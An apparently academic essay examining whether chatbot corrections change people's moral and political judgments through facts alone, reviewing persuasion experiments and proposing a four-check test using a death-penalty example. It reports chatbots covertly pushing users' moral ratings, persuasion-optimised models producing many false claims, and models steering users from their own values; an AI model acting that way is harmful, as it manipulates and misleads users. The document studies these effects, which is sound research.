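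In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how 25 language models treat users' factual claims and values. They gave the models 3,000 simulated messages testing six kinds of behaviour, and used another language model to score each reply out of ten. In the tests for correcting misinformation, the simulated user writes a paragraph full of information, including one false claim, and doesn't ask for anything. The model scores well if it points out the error. In the tests for avoiding value manipulation, the user has an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit, such as money. The model scores badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit.

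Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. A single combined score would hide that a model can do well in general and still push people away from their own values. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid triggering the models' moral and safety rules, so the result is weak evidence about how these models treat someone's opinion of the death penalty.

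The benchmark tests separately whether a model corrects a false claim and whether it respects a strange preference. It therefore also leaves out cases where a preference depends on a false claim, as it may for the woman who supports executions because she thinks they deter murderers. Suppose a user wants to pay extra for a flat whose number is a palindrome because she believes that such flats never flood. A model may talk her out of her preference by correcting her, or leave her with a false belief by respecting the preference. Since the users are simulated, the scores also can't be used to tell whether a reply would change a real person's beliefs or values.

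### Leaving a person's principles in place

In an earlier proposal, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu started from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. They imagined a computer program with some of these qualities that would advise users according to their own principles. For example, if a legislator told it that she wanted whichever punishment would save the most lives at the least risk to the innocent, it would gather the evidence and identify that punishment.

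Such an advisor is meant to influence some value judgments, since its purpose is to tell people what they ought to do. It must leave the user's principles in place, because otherwise it would no longer be advising her by her own standards. But Giubilini and Savulescu also hoped it would help people reach reflective equilibrium. If the advisor points out that two of the legislator's principles conflict and she abandons one, she may have given up a basic judgment without learning anything new about punishment.

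Mongin describes a problem that such an advisor would face. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a social scientist could set out the values of a typical trade unionist completely and consistently without endorsing any of them. But if the unionist's judgments conflict, the scientist has to decide which to drop, and if they leave gaps, how to fill them. Logic can show that the judgments conflict, but not which one to drop. Mongin suspects that social scientists may then keep the values they share and drop the others. An advisor could ask the user instead of deciding for her, though how it asked might influence her answer.

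Kanwal and Tran propose conditions on what happens to a user's beliefs and preferences over time. One of them, epistemic integrity, applies to every belief that influences the person's preferences. If b is such a belief at one step of the interaction and b′ is the same belief at the next, the condition is

expected error of b′ ≤ error of b.

The condition is that the system should not be expected to make any of these beliefs less accurate. Kanwal and Tran say the system may also help correct them where reliable evidence is available. They apply the condition only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is poor.

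This condition concerns what people end up believing, so it covers more than a rule against false sentences. It would forbid an accurate list of exonerations that was likely to make someone overestimate how many condemned prisoners are innocent. But it would permit the chatbot to correct only one of the man's two mistakes, since neither belief would become less accurate. It would also permit the vivid account of the murder, as long as the juror drew no false conclusions from it.

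In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education changed when researchers corrected the false beliefs behind them. But another of their conditions, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline.

The two conditions can conflict. When Ruth read the studies of deterrence, the value she placed on keeping the death penalty fell from +1.8 to −1.4, a change of 3.2. A system that could move her by no more than 1 at a time would have to give her the evidence in stages or withhold some of it. The conflict disappears if the baseline is different. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor, and a tutor who told Ruth the same things would have moved her just as far.

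One could instead let her credence in deterrence follow the evidence, and limit only how far the system changes the value she places on the penalty if it deters and the value she places on it if it does not. That would come close to requiring the system to change only factual beliefs directly. But the developer would then have to measure her beliefs and values separately, and in Kanwal and Tran's model both are hidden, so the system has to infer them from what she says and does.

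## Can we tell whether an AI correction changed a judgment only through the facts?

To check whether a chatbot directly changes only factual beliefs, one has to know how it changed someone's judgment, not just that it did. A chatbot that tells a woman executions do not deter murderers may also flatter her, use loaded words, or give her the impression that sensible people oppose the death penalty. Any of these could change her opinion even if she did not believe the correction.

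Recent experiments show that conversations with AI systems can change people's moral and political judgments, but few were designed to test whether new factual beliefs caused the change.

### Experiments on moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one act, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, and in another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without admitting it. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it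 talked about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67. In the control rounds, the average did not change significantly (5.58, 5.55 and 5.38). The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how much punishment participants thought the offenders deserved.

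We can't tell whether these changes came through factual beliefs, because Teng and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about the manager. The description of him is one sentence long, so participants had to guess why he promoted his relative and whom it harmed. When arguing for leniency, the chatbot was supposed to bring up things like pressure on the offender and whether the damage could be undone. A participant who became more lenient may have come to think that the manager's family had pressured him, or may have begun to care less about nepotism.

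We also don't know how much of the change lasted. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, and this chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues checked for this in control rounds with high initial ratings. These ratings did not fall during the session but had fallen two weeks later, so some of the lasting leniency might have appeared without any persuasion.

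Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used dilemmas that state what will happen, which leaves less room for participants to change their minds about the facts. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from utilitarian principles. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act would bring much less benefit, so it would be wrong by either standard.

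Psychologists calculate two scores from such answers. Let r be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefit is small, and R the share they reject when it is large. Then

utilitarian score = r − R,

rule-based score = R / (1 − r + R).

Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts with small benefits and six out of ten with large benefits has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a rule-based score of about 0.86.

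Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Two weeks later, the group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot still had a rule-based score about half a standard deviation higher than the other group's. The group that had talked to the utilitarian chatbot had a utilitarian score about three quarters of a standard deviation higher.

Since the dilemmas fix the facts, these results suggest that participants had come to give rules or consequences more weight. But Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not accept what a dilemma tells them, as happened with the story of Julie and Mark. Suppose a chatbot makes someone doubt that a sacrifice would save anybody, so she rejects eight of the ten acts with large benefits instead of six. Her utilitarian score falls from 0.3 to 0.1. This would look like a change in her values, even though only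 her factual beliefs changed and she would still approve of the sacrifice if she believed it would work.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans rated eleven policies, most of them after discussing the dilemmas with a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's rule-based inclinations, lowered their willingness to vote for the death penalty by 0.30 points on the rating scale, although the chatbots had not discussed policies. They found no significant effect of this kind on agreement with the policy. The estimate depends on a correlation between people's inclination scores and their voting intentions, so it does not establish that the change in scores caused the change in intentions.

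*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Some talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the rest read a fixed AI response to the same dilemma. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. This comparison separates the effect of talking to an AI system from the effect of reading its advice. But a conversation may give people information that the fixed response does not, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shift came from new information or from another kind of influence.

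### Experiments on political opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. In the experiments, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with each position from 0 to 100.

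The researchers randomly assigned one of several strategies to each conversation. When they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved people by 8.34 points on average, compared with 10.60 points when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Moral reframing (arguing for a position from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and personal stories) are popular among persuasion researchers, but both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

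Many of the claims were false. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of them as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

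The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the research, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A chatbot that tries to make as many claims as possible may run out of true ones and start making false ones.

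This is good evidence that factual claims help chatbots persuade people, but participants may not have believed the claims. A man who reads twenty-five statistics about rent control may forget all of them and still conclude that the chatbot knows the subject. Participants said they learned more from the more persuasive conversations, which makes it more likely that the information itself mattered. Confirming this would require measuring their beliefs about rents before and after the conversation. If someone changed their opinion because they believed a false statistic, the change came through a factual belief but was not the result of a correction.

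In the same year, Lin and colleagues published a study of voters in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) explains that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot increased support for its candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. It was more persuasive when it discussed policies than personalities. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the chatbot moved opinions by more than ten points.

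Lin and colleagues analysed 27 persuasive strategies and found that giving factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. But a candidate's supporters may have many reasons for their choice, so we cannot tell from a change in support which belief changed, or whether any did. A voter might learn something about a candidate's tax plan, or come to think that taxes matter more than abortion. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so some may have reported the change they thought it was supposed to produce.

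### Real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on their own initiative, distinguishes two ways an AI system could mislead a person about a plan to clear a forest. It could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. Or, even if she has the facts right, it could distort her value judgment by pressuring her into thinking that economic needs should override the environment.

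This is close to the distinction a developer needs, but the researchers could not observe people's values directly. They used an automated system to find conversations with the potential for distortion. For value judgments, it looked for users leaving a moral judgment to the AI. Severe potential for distorted factual beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

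In some conversations, Claude told users that another person was "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and advised them on what to do about the relationship. These words both describe and evaluate. If a woman decides she should leave her husband after Claude calls him abusive, she may have learned that a pattern of behaviour she thought was normal is dangerous, or she may have adopted Claude's verdict on behaviour she already understood. A transcript doesn't show what she would have thought if Claude had described his behaviour without calling him abusive.

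### Measuring what people believe

The clearest evidence that AI systems can change minds by giving evidence comes from research on factual beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot talk to Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and argue against it. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, they varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version reduced confidence in the theory by 10.9 points out of 100. The reduction was 11.6 points when the chatbot was told to inform people rather than persuade them, but only 3.8 when it was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

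In their second experiment, with 903 people, the standard conversation reduced confidence in a conspiracy theory by 14.6 points. A conversation about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or pets, reduced it by 1.4. So people did not lose confidence simply because they talked to a chatbot and then answered the same question again.

These experiments concern beliefs about what happened, not judgments about what is good or bad. To find out whether a new belief changed a value judgment, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) comes closer. In it, 500 American partisans talked for ten minutes to a chatbot playing a member of the other party. Before and after, they estimated the other party's views on environmental policy and rated how warmly they felt towards its members. Their estimates became 0.39 points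 more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings became warmer. People whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also tended to warm to it more.

A pleasant conversation could have made people both feel warmer towards their opponents and see them as less extreme than they had thought, so the change in belief may not have caused the change in warmth. Someone who likes the chatbot may feel friendlier towards the party it represents and be more willing to believe what it says about that party. Warmth is also not quite a value judgment, since a person can think that people ought to be kinder to their opponents without feeling warm towards them.

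### A test for corrections

One can combine the useful parts of these designs with Sen's questions about imagined facts. The test has four checks:

1. Before the correction, ask the person what they would conclude if the fact were otherwise. Afterwards, see whether their judgment changed as they predicted.
2. Ask them to suppose that their original belief was true after all, and see whether their old judgment returns.
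3. Ask them, before and after, about other judgments that do not depend on the fact. These should stay the same.
4. Give other people, selected at random, the same kind of conversation about an irrelevant fact. It should have no effect on their judgment.

Suppose Ruth's support for the death penalty depends on whether executions deter crime. Before talking to the chatbot, she reports a credence of 0.6 that they do and rates keeping the penalty at +1.8. When the researcher asks, she says she would rate it +5 if she were certain that executions deter crime and −3 if she were certain that they don't. The researcher can use these answers to predict her rating at any credence in between.

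The chatbot then shows her studies that lower her credence to 0.2. If the correction affected her only through this belief, she should now rate keeping the penalty at about −1.4. When the researcher again asks her to suppose that executions certainly deter, she should answer +5. Her view of whether relatives of murder victims should speak in court should not have changed, because she said beforehand that it had nothing to do with deterrence.

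In the fourth check, the chatbot talks to other supporters of the death penalty in the same tone and for the same length of time, but tells them that Texas, not Oklahoma, carried out the first execution by lethal injection, in 1982. This fact gives nobody a reason to support or oppose executions. If these people turn against the penalty too, something other than the evidence on deterrence must be affecting them. The conversation should be about executions rather than an unrelated topic such as pets, because people may change their minds just from thinking about executions for a while.

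Ruth could give several sets of answers after the conversation:

| What changed | Credence in deterrence | Rating if executions deter | Rating if they do not | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | +5 | −3 | +1.8 |
| Only her belief | 0.2 | +5 | −3 | −1.4 |
| Only her values | 0.6 | +3 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | +3 | −5 | −3.4 |

She opposes the penalty in the last three cases, so we could not tell from her vote what the chatbot had done. If her belief and her values both changed, her overall rating fell by 5.2, of which 3.2 came from the change in belief and 2 from the change in values.

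This division is neat only because her ratings fell by the same amount in both states. Suppose her rating if executions deter fell from +5 to +1, while her rating if they don't stayed at −3. At a credence of 0.2, her overall rating is then −2.2, a fall of 4. If we count the change in her belief first, it accounts for 3.2 of the fall and the change in her values for 0.8. If we count the change in her values first, it accounts for 2.4 and the change in her belief for 1.6. We can say that both changed, but not exactly how much of the fall came through the facts.

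### How to read the results

If Ruth's rating does not change, we should first check her credence. If it is still 0.6, she did not believe the correction, and we have learned nothing about how her judgment depends on deterrence. She may distrust the source. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. A warning that the model was politically biased made it less persuasive.

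If a person's credence fell but her rating did not, her judgment may be basic, or it may rest on other facts that the researcher has not asked about. She may also not have thought through what the new fact implies, in which case her judgment might change the next day. Ratings are better to record than votes, because a correction can weaken someone's support without changing her vote.

If Ruth's judgment changes as she forecast, that is evidence that the change came through the fact, but she might also have remembered her forecast and wanted to seem consistent. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people about their preferences can change them. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die. A researcher could test whether making a forecast affects later judgments by asking only half the participants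 for one and comparing the two halves afterwards.

If her rating doesn't match the forecast, the chatbot may have influenced her in some other way, or she may have predicted her own reaction badly, as people often do. She may also have learned more than one thing. If the chatbot mentioned wrongful convictions while discussing deterrence, her +5 might fall because of a new belief about the courts, so the researcher should ask about other beliefs the conversation might have affected.

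The second check helps to find changes in judgment that persist without the factual belief that supposedly caused them. Suppose Ruth says after the conversation that she would oppose executions even if they deterred murderers. If she had said the opposite an hour earlier, the chatbot probably did more than correct a belief about deterrence. But there are innocent explanations. The conversation may have prompted her to think of a new objection, or she may find it hard to imagine that executions deter murderers after reading so much evidence that they do not. And if her old judgment does return, she may only be repeating what she said before.

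The third check can fail if a judgment depends on the corrected fact in a way the researcher did not expect. If Ruth learns that executions don't deter murderers, she might conclude that long prison sentences don't deter burglars, and revise her opinion of those too. That would be ordinary inference. It would be more worrying if she also became more favourable to higher taxes, since the evidence on executions doesn't seem to give her a reason for that. Even if all her other judgments stay the same, the chatbot could have influenced only her opinion of the death penalty, for instance by describing an execution in horrible detail.

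The fourth check covers effects that any conversation in that style might have, such as those of flattery or a wish to please the chatbot. It doesn't cover influence that comes with the relevant fact. To test for that, researchers could describe the same studies to another group in the plainest possible words. A single written message is easier to control than a conversation, and Costello and colleagues estimated that one message had 79% of the effect of a full conversation on conspiracy beliefs. But Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message on political issues. A chatbot might therefore pass the test with a fixed message and still influence people improperly in conversation.

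Small samples can make a chatbot look harmless. Costello and colleagues note that most comparisons in their first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect. If changes in people's ratings of the death penalty have a standard deviation of 2 points, a study needs about 250 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of half a point. A developer who tested fifty people and found no significant effect of an irrelevant fact would therefore have little evidence that the fact had no effect.

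The fourth check also compares groups, so it can't establish why Ruth in particular changed her mind. The first three can be applied to a single person, but people's ratings vary a little from day to day for no obvious reason, so a rating of −1.9 from her instead of −1.4 is probably not worth investigating. A gap of that size is worth investigating when hundreds of people who receive the same correction end up, on average, half a point below their forecasts.

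### Choices do not determine beliefs and values separately

Everything in the table depends on what Ruth says about herself. Since people can be wrong about why they hold their opinions, a researcher might prefer to work out Ruth's beliefs and values from her choices. In decision theory, choices can reveal both, but only if the researcher assumes that certain things have the same value whatever the facts are.

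In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed how much depends on this assumption. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow. A man is indifferent between a bet that pays 100 yen if the rate is 100 and a bet that pays 200 yen if the rate is 200. If he cares about dollars, each bet pays him one dollar if he wins, so he must think the two rates equally likely. If he cares about yen, the second bet pays twice as much, so he must think the rate of 100 is twice as likely (a probability of 2/3). His choices fit both descriptions, so to decide between them we have to know whether it is a dollar or a yen that has the same value to him at both rates.

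Choices generally depend on credences multiplied by values. So if a person's credence in a state rises and the value they give to everything in that state falls by the same factor, none of their choices change. Decision theorists call values that vary in this way state-dependent utilities.

After reading the studies, Ruth has a credence of 0.2 in deterrence, so the value of keeping the penalty is

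0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−3) = 1 − 2.4 = −1.4.

Now imagine that the studies had no effect on her credence, which is still 0.6, but that she has come to care a third as much about everything that happens if executions deter, and twice as much about everything that happens if they don't. Then the value of keeping the penalty is

0.6 × 5/3 + 0.4 × (−6) = 1 − 2.4 = −1.4.

The chatbot changed only her belief in the first case and only her values in the second. She would make the same choices in both cases, about the death penalty and everything else.

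Asking her to bet on deterrence would not distinguish the two cases. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays $10 if executions deter and one that pays $5 if they don't. In the first case, her probability of deterrence is 0.2. If a dollar is always worth 1 to her, the bets are worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. In the second case, her probability is 0.6. If a dollar is worth 1/3 to her when executions deter and 2 when they don't, the bets are again worth 0.6 × 10 × 1/3 = 2 and 0.4 × 5 × 2 = 4. She chooses the $5 bet in both cases.

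It would be very odd for the value of a dollar to depend on whether executions deter murderers, so we can reasonably reject the second description of Ruth. But we reject it because of what we already assume about people, not because of her choices. The assumption is less safe in other cases, such as that of a man who bets that he has a fatal illness, since he may have much less use for money if he wins.

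Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also showed how to settle the matter with hypothetical choices in which an imaginary lottery decides both what the person gets and which state of the world holds. Ruth, for instance, might be asked whether she would rather live in a world where executions deter murder and remain legal, or one where they don't deter it and have been abolished. Because the lottery fixes the probability of each state, her own credence in deterrence doesn't affect her answer. But no real lottery can determine whether executions deter murder, so the researcher has to rely on what Ruth says she would choose.

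The problem affects the developer's claim more than it affects Sen's distinction. Multiplying a value by a positive number never changes its sign, so however we divide Ruth's choices into beliefs and values, she favours keeping the penalty if executions deter and opposes it if they don't. If she is consistent, we can tell from her choices that her judgment depends on deterrence, but not whether a particular change in her judgment came from a change in what she believes or in what she cares about.

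### Values and mistakes

The argument so far assumes that Ruth chooses consistently, but real people make mistakes, which creates another way to misread their choices. The stubborn man went on supporting executions after accepting that they deter nobody. He would vote the same way whether he valued executions for their own sake or valued only having fewer murders and had failed to draw the obvious conclusion.

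In 2018, the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this problem is very general. They described a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how they turn what they want into actions. Many combinations of the two fit any given behaviour. For example, the stubborn man could be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does. He could be perfectly irrational and want the opposite, so that he always chooses what he likes least. Or he could want nothing and act out of habit.

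Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not rule out such absurd ones, because they are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Once we have described how the man behaves, it takes only a short addition to say that he wants to behave in exactly that way. A realistic account, on which he cares about safety and justice but sometimes reasons badly, is probably more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

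An AI system that learns about its users by watching what they do could not work out from the stubborn man's votes, however many it observed, whether he is rational or reasons badly. If it assumes he is rational, it will conclude that he values executions for their own sake and that evidence on deterrence is irrelevant to him, but if it assumes he reasons badly, it may keep presenting the same evidence to try to change his mind.

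Despite these results, people work out one another's values all the time, because they assume that others reason roughly as they do and usually mean what they say. A researcher running the test on Ruth has to assume this too. If she says she turned against executions because they don't deter murderers, and her other answers fit, it would be unreasonable to insist that she might secretly want the opposite of everything she chooses. But a developer who reports that its chatbot changed only her beliefs should say which assumptions it made about her, since someone who rejected them could accept the same data and still disagree.
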